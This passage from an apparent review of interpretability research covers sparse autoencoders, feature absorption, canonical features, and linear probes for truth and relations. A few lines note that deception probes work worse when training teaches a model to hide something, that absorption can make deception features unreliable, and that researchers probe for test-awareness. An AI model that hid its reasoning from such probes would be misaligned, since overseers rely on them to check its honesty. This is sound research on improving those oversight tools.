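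A variable split across several entries can sometimes be recovered by grouping them. Bhalla and colleagues grouped entries by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active on its own. The groups included temperature, colours, political bias and a variable nobody had looked for, the degree of uncertainty or measurement error in scientific text. Engels and colleagues had used the similarity of directions for their circles, but it did not separate the groups in a small comparison with three features for each of three curves. Bhalla and colleagues consider such grouping unreliable and see it as a stopgap until there are methods designed to find curves from the start.

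### Storing order by magnitude

Circles and curves still occupy a definite set of directions. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) describe a code in which variables share the same directions and differ only in magnitude. They trained recurrent networks to read up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them. Between reading and repeating, the network has to hold the whole sequence in one activation.

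A single unit shows how this can work. Let each of two symbols be A, stored as 1, or B, stored as −1, and let

h = s₁ + s₂/3

The sign of h gives the first symbol. Subtracting that symbol's value from h leaves s₂/3, whose sign gives the second. From the lowest value of h to the highest, the four sequences are BB, BA, AB and AA. The second symbol therefore alternates between B and A, so no single threshold on h separates its two values. A linear regression from h explains only 10% of the second symbol's variance.

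The trained networks do the subtraction while they repeat the sequence. They output the symbol with the largest magnitude, receive it back as their next input, and remove it from the activation, which makes the next symbol the largest. Csordás and colleagues compare the result to the layers of an onion. To test it, they learned one direction for each symbol and one set of scales for each position, then tried to replace a symbol by adding the scaled difference between the new direction and the old one. The table gives the share of sequences that the network then repeated with the intended change, for this method and for two methods that assume separate directions for each position or for each pair of neighbouring symbols:

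| Units in the network | Separate positions | Separate pairs | Magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

All the networks performed the task with at least 95% accuracy. In the networks with 64 units, both linear probes and probes with hidden layers failed to recover the sequence from the activation, but a probe that removed one symbol at a time recovered it almost perfectly. A researcher who relied on standard probes would have wrongly concluded that these networks did not store the sequence they were about to repeat.

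This is a counterexample to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, but a narrow one. The code suits sequences that a network reads back in order, and it appeared only in small networks, which had 64 units or fewer to represent 270 combinations of symbol and position. Networks of the same size that did not receive their own outputs as inputs used separate directions. The magnitude method also works on the largest networks, which do have separate directions, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses the code. Nobody has yet shown such a code in a transformer. Csordás and colleagues suspect that one could emerge, because large language models also have to fit many features into relatively few dimensions.

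### What autoencoders leave out

If language models relied heavily on codes like these, sparse autoencoders should fail to reconstruct part of the models' activations, however large the dictionary. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error h − ĥ, where h is an activation and ĥ is its reconstruction, in hundreds of autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

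They first tested how much of the error is a linear function of the activation. Suppose the features have perpendicular directions of length 1 and the dictionary lacks only the one with direction W. The error is then

h − ĥ = (W · h)W

which is exactly linear in h. A missing direction therefore leaves a linearly predictable error. The best linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vectors, depending on the model, layer and dictionary, and about half in a typical case. The size of the error was easier to predict: a linear probe explained 70% to 95% of the variation in its squared length. The linear map was not just undoing shrinkage, because its predictions pointed in a clearly different direction from the activation itself.

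In the middle layers of Gemma 2, larger dictionaries reduced the linear part of the error. For a fixed number of active entries per token, the remainder stayed a roughly constant share of the activation's variance. If the trend continues, no dictionary of this kind will remove it. A new autoencoder trained on the remainder left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and learned features that were somewhat harder to interpret. Both parts harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so neither is just noise that has no effect on the output.

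These results fit the idea that models contain something other than a sparse sum of directions, but they don't establish it. The autoencoder is nonlinear, since it sets small activities to zero, and its mistakes can enter the remainder. When Engels and colleagues tried a slower, more thorough search for the best active entries, the total error fell by 3% to 5% but the nonlinear part hardly changed, which makes a poor encoder a less likely cause. Curves may not be the cause either, because a dictionary can cover a curve with many short stretches and reconstruct it well. If an error is linearly predictable, the missing material lies along directions, but we still don't know how many there are or what they mean.

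### Computing on encrypted values

A system can compute with variables without holding them in readable form. Lampinen and colleagues illustrate this with homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. The intermediate results are encrypted too, and only someone with the key can read them.

A simplified scheme shows the principle. To hide a bit m, choose a secret odd number p and publish

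c = m + 2r + pq

where r is a small random number and q a large one. To decrypt, take the remainder of c after division by p and check whether it is odd. With p = 101, the number 714 = 1 + 2·3 + 101·7 hides a 1, and 1,216 = 0 + 2·2 + 101·12 hides a 0. Their sum, 1,930, leaves a remainder of 11, which is odd, and so hides a 1, the XOR of the two bits. Their product, 868,224, leaves 28, which is even, and so hides a 0, which is 1 only when both bits are. XOR and multiplication are enough to build any computation on bits, and whoever adds and multiplies the large numbers never learns what they stand for.

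None of the methods in the preceding sections would work on a network built on such a scheme. Ordinary networks pose a milder version of the same problem because they can encode XOR in many ways.

There are practical reasons to doubt that training produces anything similar. Lampinen and colleagues point out that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many uses, and suggest that the need for efficient computation may push trained networks towards simpler formats. The random parts also grow with each operation. After enough multiplications, the remainder exceeds p and decryption fails, so practical schemes need extra computation to keep it small. The code is also fragile, since changing 714 to 715 changes the hidden bit from 1 to 0. Networks compute with rounded numbers and learn by small adjustments to their weights, which favours codes where a small change has a small effect, as in a linear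 code.

Separately trained networks also often end up with similar representations, which would be surprising if each encoded information in its own arbitrary way. Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. Efficiency and the way networks learn may restrict them all to similar formats. Or the similarity may come mostly from the easiest features, which dominate such comparisons. In that case, it is weak evidence about how networks store the harder ones.

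## Is there one correct way to split activations into features?

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations find different features depending on the size of the dictionary, the limit on activity and even the random seed. They should agree if they find the features the network actually uses, as many researchers hope they will. Some theorems guarantee a single correct list of features, but nobody has shown that language models meet their assumptions. Even when a network does have clear features, a different list can have a lower training loss, and this affects general concepts most.

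### Colours and shapes

Suppose a network is given pictures of red or blue triangles and squares, and represents each picture as the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. The four directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The activation for a red triangle is r + t, where r is the direction for red and t is the direction for triangle. A dictionary could have one entry for each colour and each shape, or one for each combination, such as "red triangle". Both dictionaries have four entries and can rebuild every activation exactly with the fixed offset at zero.

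The activity penalty is lower for the dictionary of combinations. With separate entries for colour and shape, two entries are active on every picture, and their total activity is 2. With combinations, a single entry along (r + t)/√2 is enough, and its activity is √2, or about 1.41. No dictionary can achieve a lower total, because the total activity cannot be smaller than the length of the activation it rebuilds.

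The network may still use colour and shape separately. A later layer can get the colour by reading r alone, and a linear probe trained on labelled pictures would do the same. But this dictionary has no entry for "red", and setting "red triangle" to zero removes the shape along with the colour.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary needs six entries to represent each colour and shape separately, and nine to represent every combination, so a small dictionary might learn the separate colours and shapes and a large one the combinations. Learning the combinations makes the general concept harder to detect with a single entry than the specific one. With 50 equally common shapes, "red" is split across 50 entries, each of which detects only one in 50 red objects, while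 "red triangle" has its own entry.

However, a network sometimes has to represent combinations of features. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes the binding problem. If a scene contains a blue triangle and a red square, adding the directions for blue, red, triangle and square gives the same activation as for a blue square and a red triangle. A network that has to distinguish these scenes must also represent something about which colour goes with which shape, so the right dictionary depends on what the network does with its activations.

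### Splitting and absorption

Training a larger dictionary often splits one broad feature into several narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting. In an early example, a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied splitting using features for a token's first letter, where the correct labels are not in dispute. One dictionary for Gemma 2 2B had separate entries for lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". They didn't consider this a serious problem, because a researcher can easily find both entries and combine them. They were more concerned about feature absorption, where a general entry appears to work but fails to activate in cases where a more specific entry activates instead.

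One entry responded to tokens starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It did not respond to "short", although a linear probe recognised the S and the model could spell the word. An entry for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction had only about a fifth as large an S component as the first entry's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Deleting the "short" entry strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but deleting what remained of it after the researchers removed the S component had no significant effect.

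A short calculation shows why training favours this. Let a be the direction of a general feature and b that of a specific one that occurs only together with it. Both have length 1, and the angle between them is θ. Start from the correct dictionary, in which the specific feature has activity z. Now add a small amount ε of a to the specific entry's direction, and lower the general entry's activity by εz whenever the specific one is active. The rebuilt activation stays the same. The penalty on the general entry falls by εz, while the penalty on the specific entry rises by only about εz cos θ, so the total changes by

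−εz(1 − cos θ)

This is negative unless the two directions coincide, so the correct dictionary is never the best one. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves more generally that with an activity penalty, an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that turns on only while another is active. So if a dictionary has the narrower "base64" features but no general one, that is no evidence that the network lacks a general feature.

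Chanin and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulation with four perpendicular features and four dictionary entries. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When a specific feature could occur only together with a general one, the entry for the general feature stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present. The entries for the two unrelated features remained correct.

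The researchers found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It also occurred with TopK autoencoders, which have no activity penalty but limit how many entries can be active at once, so using one entry instead of two is still an advantage. Larger dictionaries and stricter limits on activity produced more absorption. The researchers' count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main entry is completely inactive and a single other entry accounts for most of the effect.

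First letters are surface features, but absorption depends on how general a feature is, not how abstract. If a dictionary has one entry for deception and another for a common kind of deception, the general entry could fail to activate on that kind. Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption makes dictionary features unreliable for detecting behaviour such as deception, although they did not test features for such behaviour.

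### Taking dictionary features apart

Leask and colleagues call a list of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature on it divides into smaller ones. To test completeness, they compared dictionaries for GPT-2 with 768 to 98,304 entries. They added entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, and any entry that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary had missed.

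Of the larger dictionary's 1,536 entries, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary of 768, including an entry for the phrase "make sure". On tokens where this entry was active, reconstruction error was higher than on other tokens, by 0.29 for the larger dictionary and 0.59 for the smaller one. Adding other new entries to the smaller dictionary made its reconstruction worse, because it already covered the same information, which was then counted twice. Some of these entries resembled several of the smaller dictionary's entries, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square".

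To test whether features are atomic, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries, treating each direction as if it were an activation. This meta-autoencoder had 2,304 entries and used an average of four per direction. It divided a feature for Albert Einstein into pieces for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. A feature for the Android operating system was divided into pieces for mobile phones, operating systems and, less plausibly, Californian cities. Given descriptions of the pieces, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

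The pieces were similar to the entries of ordinary dictionaries of about the same size, which suggests that large dictionaries partly recombine what small ones contain. But the pieces accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest could include something specific to Einstein. A network might also represent Einstein as an individual and add the "scientist" direction because later layers use it. So the network could still have a separate feature for Einstein, even though the features share components.

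Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete and atomic list of features, and they recommend trying several sizes for each task. They studied only two language models, and their dictionaries were all smaller than those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Nested dictionaries and concept hierarchies

In 2025, Bussmann and colleagues proposed a design that keeps general features while the dictionary grows. Their Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, orders its entries and has to rebuild the activation several times, using only the first m₁ entries, then the first m₂, and so on. Its main loss is

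Σ ‖h − ĥₘ‖²

where ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m entries and the sum runs over the chosen sizes. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first entries and "short" comes later. If the general entry goes silent on "short", the smallest reconstruction loses the S, and the later entry cannot make up for it. The loss thus penalises absorption directly.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) reviews benchmark results for Gemma 2 2B in which the nested design substantially reduced absorption, splitting and the learning of combinations, with competitive reconstruction. But entries within a nested group can still be redundant or mixed, and separate training runs don't reliably find the same entries.

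They use their own method to try to find a stable core of features. After each training run, they keep the entries from the innermost group that matter most to the model's predictions, freeze the weights that detect them, and retrain everything else. After seven rounds with a dictionary of about 65,000 entries, 197 had been chosen in both of the last two rounds. Freezing the weights makes an entry more likely to be chosen again, so even 197 may overstate how many features independent runs would share.

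Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested in June 2026 whether dictionaries contain general concepts with more specific ones beneath them. They used only image data, from three image encoders, and compared six designs. Most designs don't produce an explicit hierarchy, so the researchers linked a general feature to a specific one if it was usually active whenever the specific one was. For CLIP, four of the designs gave these results, averaged over three runs:

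| Design | Features in the hierarchy | Groups of a parent and its children | Features at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| Matryoshka with nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka with nested activity limits | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| Built-in two-level hierarchy | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |

The ordinary TopK dictionary contained sensible groups, but almost all of them had just two levels. Only the version with nested activity limits, which rebuilds the activation with different numbers of active entries, produced many deeper groups. It placed chickens under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens. It also placed angels under birds, and grouped swimming pools with billiard tables, presumably because the captions in CLIP's training data use the word "pool" for both. In the design with a built-in hierarchy, lower-level features were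 hardly ever more specific in meaning than their parents.

The Matryoshka designs reduced the absorption in which the general feature fails to activate, but a partial form remained. When both features were active, a stronger specific feature tended to come with a weaker general one. Using the general feature's activation to measure the strength of the concept would therefore underestimate the concept on some of the clearest examples. The tests are also limited because they measure a feature's specificity by the similarity of an encoder's representations of the images that activate it, not by human judgments.

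### Disagreement between training runs

Two autoencoders can also learn different features when their size and training data are the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same Llama 3 8B activations, starting each autoencoder from different random weights. According to Delisle and Tan, only about 30% of the features in one run had a counterpart in another.

Delisle and Tan found that the features that matter most to a model are less stable across runs than features overall. They ranked features by how much the model's prediction error rises when a feature is set to zero, and counted two features as a match if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7. In five models, 47–63% of all features had a match in another run, but only 5–11% of the 50 most important did.

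They traced this to the massive activations described earlier, which put most of the variance on one principal component. A TopK autoencoder can rebuild a value s along that component with one entry that points exactly the right way. It can also use two entries that lean away from it by an angle φ on opposite sides, each with activity

s / (2 cos φ)

The sideways parts then cancel. Any φ below 90 degrees works equally well, and so do arrangements with more entries, so each run ends up with a different set. These entries also look more important than they are, because setting one of them to zero leaves the sideways part of the others uncancelled, which harms the model. In four models, removing only the sideways part reproduced 88–100% of the damage.

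Their remedy is to remove the first principal component before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised agreement among the top 50 features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In the two Gemma 2 models, where the component is less dominant, agreement was already about 90%. But agreement across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain why runs disagree about the features researchers are most likely to examine, but not why they disagree about many others.

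A penalty on activity also helps, because the total activity in the example is s/cos φ, which is smallest when φ is zero. Adding one to a TopK autoencoder for GPT-2 raised agreement among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9% and hardly changed the reconstruction. But the same kind of penalty favours a single "red triangle" feature over separate "red" and "triangle" features, so agreement between runs does not prove that a dictionary matches the network's own features. Both runs may have the same bias. Disagreement can also be less serious than it looks. Delisle and Tan cite a study by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), which found that the spaces spanned by groups of features largely recur even when the individual features do not.

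### What theory can guarantee

Without further assumptions, unlabelled data cannot single out one set of latent variables. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. Then so are

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The second pair could produce any data that the first pair could, so the data can't show which pair is the original. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that this problem extends beyond normal distributions. For any set of independent continuous latent variables, infinitely many thoroughly mixed alternatives fit the data equally well. A method can recover the original variables only with assumptions about them or about how they produce the data.

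Sparsity is one such assumption. If z₁ and z₂ are each independently nonzero 10% of the time, the original pair has 0.2 nonzero values per input on average. The mixed pair has 0.38, because both of its members are nonzero whenever either original is. A method that looks for the sparsest description can therefore pick out the original pair.

Klindt and colleagues combine this idea with a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues (2024). It says that the activations of a classifier are a linear function of the latent variables, provided that the data cluster around the classes in a particular way and training finds the best possible solution. Results from a field called compressed sensing then show when a sparse description can be recovered from a linear mixture. If at most K of N latent variables are active at once, the number of units M has to exceed a constant times

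K log(N/K)

With a million variables and at most 100 active, this expression is about 920, so a layer with a few thousand units might be large enough.

Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the two parts make different assumptions. The theorem about classifiers assumes as many units as latent variables, while superposition means there are fewer units than variables. The theorem also assumes that the variables lie on a sphere, not that they are sparse. Even when a unique sparse description exists, an ordinary sparse autoencoder may miss it, because its encoder computes only weighted sums followed by a ReLU.

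Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, prove a result for models that predict the next token. They assume that text comes from hidden concepts with a limited number of values, such as the topic or the tone, and that the text almost determines those values. The activation f(x) before the output is then approximately

f(x) ≈ A · log p(c | x) + b

where log p(c | x) lists the log probability of every combination of concept values given the text x, and A and b are fixed. This helps to explain why linear probes work so well.

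The theorem depends on a diversity condition. Switching from a reference next token to another changes the probability of each combination, which gives one list of changes per token. The number of linearly independent lists must be one less than the number of combinations, which is the maximum because the changes in each list add up to zero. The activation also needs about as many dimensions as there are combinations. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, so no current model could meet the condition exactly for a realistic number of concepts.

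The matrix A is also unknown and can mix the concepts in any invertible way. The theorem therefore supports the view that concepts are linearly readable, but it does not determine which directions belong in a dictionary. Choosing them again requires an assumption such as sparsity.

### Atomic features and the strong feature hypothesis

The strong feature hypothesis is the view that a network's entire computation consists of operations on directions, each with one meaning that people can understand. If it were true, a large enough dictionary would describe the network completely, and researchers could check that dictionary for dangerous features. Few people defend it in this form, but plans to catalogue every feature depend on something like it.

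Critics doubt that the world divides into simple concepts. "Dog" might be one concept or a summary of many breeds. A larger dictionary can't settle which, because a dictionary with one entry for every training example would reconstruct all the activations without explaining them. Some features may also have a clear role in the model's computation but correspond to nothing outside it, like a loop counter in a program. A researcher who looked only at the texts that activate such a feature might never work out what it does.

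The most direct reply is the theory in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026). It assumes that every activation is a sum of at most K features, called atoms, from a fixed list, and that sparse combinations of atoms remain distinguishable in the activations. The paper proves that if the atoms occur in all combinations and at sufficiently varied strengths, no dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K active entries. Any dictionary with fewer entries than there are atoms needs at least 2K active entries for some inputs.

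The coloured-shapes example is consistent with this theorem because all its features had strength 1. If strengths vary, the activations for a faintly red, clear triangle and a strongly red, faint triangle point in different directions, so a single "red triangle" entry cannot rebuild both. With strengths of 1 and 2, the entry misses a tenth of the activation's squared length.

A second theorem covers dictionaries with fewer entries than there are atoms. It guarantees that a well-trained dictionary with m entries finds every atom that is common enough relative to the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common atom occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i², a dictionary four times as large is guaranteed to find only about twice as many atoms, though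 dictionaries did better in simulations.

The researchers tested the theory using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-direction dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, while the overlap for principal components was usually near zero and at most 15%.

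A third prediction is that general features lost through splitting should return in still larger dictionaries. The table shows how often the best entry for the prefix "a" in one of the models responded to four more specific prefixes:

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

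In the middle dictionary, the entries for "ab", "ap" and "as" each included part of the "a" direction. The largest dictionary had separate entries for "a" and for the specific prefixes. But the larger dictionaries could also use more entries at once. When the researchers let the smaller ones use just as many, the dip disappeared, so a tight limit on active entries may be the main cause of splitting.

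Peng and colleagues take these results as support for atoms. The results are evidence against the view that larger dictionaries only cut concepts into finer pieces. It is less clear whether the models use the matched features, because the study did not intervene on the activations. It also did not test the inner layers of a language model. Between the two models, about 11,000 features matched closely, or 8% of the largest dictionaries.

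Dorrell's analysis suggests the opposite. As a dictionary trained with an activity penalty grows, it keeps dividing the data until each direction in which activations lie has its own entry. Every mixture of red and triangle would then count as a separate feature. The two theories differ because Peng and colleagues limit the number of active entries to the true K, so a dictionary gains nothing by using fewer, whereas under an activity penalty it always gains by reducing activity further. Nobody knows the true K for a language model, or whether there is one.

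Even with a unique list of atoms, the strong feature hypothesis would face the objection that a network can have knowledge or goals that no feature represents. A chess program may choose one move over another because a search through many positions scored it higher. The program stores its decision, but the reason lies in the whole search and need not appear as a feature anywhere. Likewise, a network's knowledge of how a knight moves could consist only in how its parts behave. If every such ability needed a stored rule, some other part would have to apply that rule, which would require another rule, and so on without end. Critics who make this argument accept that many concepts are directions and that dictionaries help to find them, but they would not infer that a model has no dangerous goal just because its dictionary has no feature for one.

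## Which abstract concepts can be read from current language models?

Researchers can look for a specific concept without a complete list of a network's features, but they need labelled examples of the concept and a way to check that a probe has learned it rather than something that usually comes with it. Linear probes pass demanding checks of this kind for the truth of simple statements, and somewhat easier ones for the relations between people or objects in a short description. Probes for deception work well when a prompt makes the model lie, but much worse when training has taught the model to hide something. Researchers have also probed for a model's awareness of being tested, but they have no known answers to compare the readings with.

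### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, asked whether language models represent truth in the same way across different subjects and sentence forms. They built datasets from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" and "x is larger than y", using only facts that the models had very probably learned. For other datasets, they inserted "not", replaced "larger" with "smaller", or joined two statements with "and" or "or". Statements within a dataset differ in little except whether they are true. If a probe also works on a dataset it was not trained on, it can't be relying on the words of one template, because almost everything besides truth changes from one dataset to another.

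They studied three sizes of LLaMA 2, a family of open models from Meta. To find where a model stores the truth of a statement, they gave it a few statements marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unmarked statement that Chicago is in Canada. They then took activations from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", copied them one at a time into the original run, and measured how far the answer moved towards TRUE. Activations over the end of the statement, including the full stop, had a strong effect, so they used those for their probes.

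Their preferred probe needs no optimisation. It takes the average activation of the true statements, μ₊, and that of the false ones, μ₋, and uses the difference:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

A new statement counts as true if θ · h is positive, where h is its activation minus the dataset average. Logistic regression finds the weights that best separate the two groups, which can point in a different direction from θ. In the earlier example, where the activation is (p + q, q), the difference of means gives p's own direction, (1, 0), if p and q are independent, while logistic regression ends up near (1, −1), the weights that cancel q. Those weights classify better, but (1, 0) is the right vector to add to an activation to switch p on. For test statements from the same dataset as the training ones, Marks and Tegmark restore the cancellation by using Σ⁻¹θ as the weights, where Σ is the covariance of the activations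 within the two groups.

In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, did not show the same structure. Its activations for number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether the sentence contained "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", but in the 70-billion model they separated in the same direction. Marks and Tegmark take this as a sign that larger models represent more general concepts, although three models from one family are weak evidence for a trend.

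### Truth or likely text

Language models predict text, so a probe meant to detect truth might instead detect how likely the text is. The truth of a statement and the log probability that the largest model assigns to it have a correlation of 0.85 for the statements about cities and 0.95 for the translations. When the statements are negated, the correlations become −0.63 and −0.89. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model rates France as the most likely country, which would make the statement false. A probe that detected likely text would therefore get most negated statements wrong.

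To test this directly, Marks and Tegmark also collected 10,000 pieces of text that state no facts, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, and trained probes to tell the two kinds apart. The probes did well on the translations but worse than chance on some datasets where truth and likelihood conflict. The models therefore represent something relevant to truth beyond the plausibility of the text.

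The results of their interventions are less tidy. They added θ to the activations of false statements and measured the effect as

(D′ − D₋) / (D₊ − D₋)

where D is the average probability of the answer TRUE minus that of FALSE: D₋ for false statements, D₊ for true ones, and D′ for false ones after the change. A value of 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does real truths. In the 13-billion model, the difference of means from the city statements and their negations scored 0.85, while logistic regression on the same data scored 0.33. The two classify the translations about equally well, so a probe's accuracy says little about whether its weights are a good direction for interventions.

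The difference of means for likely text scored 0.70, even though it is useless as a truth classifier. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is partly because the test statements were translations, where likelihood and truth nearly coincide. In the largest model, the two kinds of direction differed more when the aim was to make true statements look false. The truth direction scored 0.95 and the likely-text direction scored 0.27.

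### Why negation broke earlier probes

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) showed that truth probes can fail on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt an earlier method by Azaria and Mitchell, which trains small neural networks on affirmative statements, and applied it to a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. The probes were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts left out of the training data, but only 37–41% accurate on negated scientific facts. Adding the affirmative versions of these facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53–60%.

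They also tested a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It takes pairs consisting of a statement and its negation and trains a probe to minimise

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

where p₊ and p₋ are its outputs for the two. The first term is small if the outputs add up to 1, and the second if one of them is close to 0. A truth probe would meet both demands, but so would a probe that outputs 1 for every sentence without "not" and 0 for every sentence with it. At the last layer, the average outputs were 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, and accuracy was 55%. A correction meant to hide the grammatical form had not prevented this.

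Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failures with two directions instead of one. They describe an activation as

h ≈ μ + τ·g + τs·k

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and s is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Along the general direction g, true statements always lie on the same side. Along k, they lie on one side if affirmative and on the other if negated.

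Among affirmative statements, truth moves the activation along g + k, so a difference-of-means probe trained on them uses g + k as its weights. If g and k are perpendicular, the probe outputs τ(‖g‖² + ‖k‖²) on affirmative statements and τ(‖g‖² − ‖k‖²) on negated ones. When k is longer than g, the output on negated statements has the wrong sign, and the probe scores below chance on them. The direction k is the XOR pattern from the theory of Yang and colleagues, with truth and negation in place of shape and colour.

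Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions to LLaMA 3 8B and found the same structure in Gemma 7B and LLaMA 2 13B. Their new method, a classifier based on g, was 94% accurate on topics missing from its training data. Ordinary logistic regression did just as well, so the gain came from including negated statements in the training data, not from the new method. Both were less accurate on statements with "and" and "or", at 75% for the new method and 70% for logistic regression.

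*Truth is Universal* also tested its classifier on 52 role-play scenarios. In one, an estate agent who needs to sell a house with hidden termites tells the buyer it has no insect problems. One of the researchers sorted the replies by hand and left out the ambiguous ones. On the remaining 104, the classifier was 95% accurate (93.8% in the paper's conference slides), compared with 79% for logistic regression.

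### What a truth probe may track instead

Levinstein and Herrmann's main objection applies even to probes that handle negation. A probe learns to predict labels, and people can label only statements whose truth they agree on. Such statements tend to be commonly believed, easy to verify online and socially acceptable to assert, so a probe for "true and commonly believed" would score as well on them as a probe for truth. Researchers can build datasets that rule out some of these alternatives, as the tests with "not" and with likely text do, but they can't rule out all of them without including statements they are unable to label. Marks and Tegmark concede that their data don't separate truth from common belief or verifiability.

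The objection matters most for questions people don't know the answer to, which is where a probe would be most useful. On those questions, a probe for what most people believe would give false reassurance.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that informative activations aren't enough to show that a model believes something. In their example, an investor makes good forecasts by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong about shares. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't his beliefs, because he doesn't act on them. Following a proposal by Harding, Levinstein and Herrmann require that an activation pattern carries information about a property, that the model uses the pattern, and that the pattern can be wrong. Marks and Tegmark's interventions are evidence that a model uses such a pattern, though only when it labels statements TRUE or FALSE.

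Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer one reason why ordinary training might produce a truth direction. They trained a one-layer transformer on data where true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The network first memorised individual facts. Much later it learned to separate true from false linearly, which helped it predict the statements that followed. On this account, training favours tracking whether the text so far comes from a reliable source. That is close to tracking truth, but a mostly reliable source can still repeat a popular error.

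### Relations between entities

Truth is one yes-or-no label per sentence. "Bob is Alice's father, and Mary is her mother" also describes a structure, in which it matters who is related to whom and how. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, tested whether a model lays out such a structure as a kind of map. Their probe learns a matrix B and calculates

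δ = B(hᵢ − hⱼ)

for the activations of two entities. The length of δ should reflect how many steps apart the entities are in the structure. Its direction should show the type of relation, by matching a prototype that the probe learns for each type.

The labels come from structures that the researchers generated: family trees, metro maps, arrangements of objects, orderings of variables, and people who help or follow one another. They described each structure in many ways, with the relations in random order. Because related entities tend to appear close together in a description, the researchers listed all the entities again at the end, in a fixed order, and took the activations from that list.

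In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances was about 0.80 on new structures. For the type of relation, it was between 0.5 and 0.7. The same probe scored close to zero on a network with random weights, so width alone does not explain the result. For family trees, the type was fairly readable even in early layers, probably because first names indicate gender, a surface clue that helps only with the type.

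The probe also worked on names and phrasings absent from its training data, although less well. It did even worse on larger structures. Adding just two entities cut its score for relation type by more than half for metro maps and for who helps or follows whom. Moving activations along a relation's direction changed the model's answers to questions about the structure, so the model probably uses this layout to some extent.

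### Moral categories and human aims

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a probe for each of six moral categories from a psychological theory, including care, fairness, loyalty and authority. The models were three versions of OLMo, an open model family from the research institute Ai2, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each category, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, matched for length, structure and topic.

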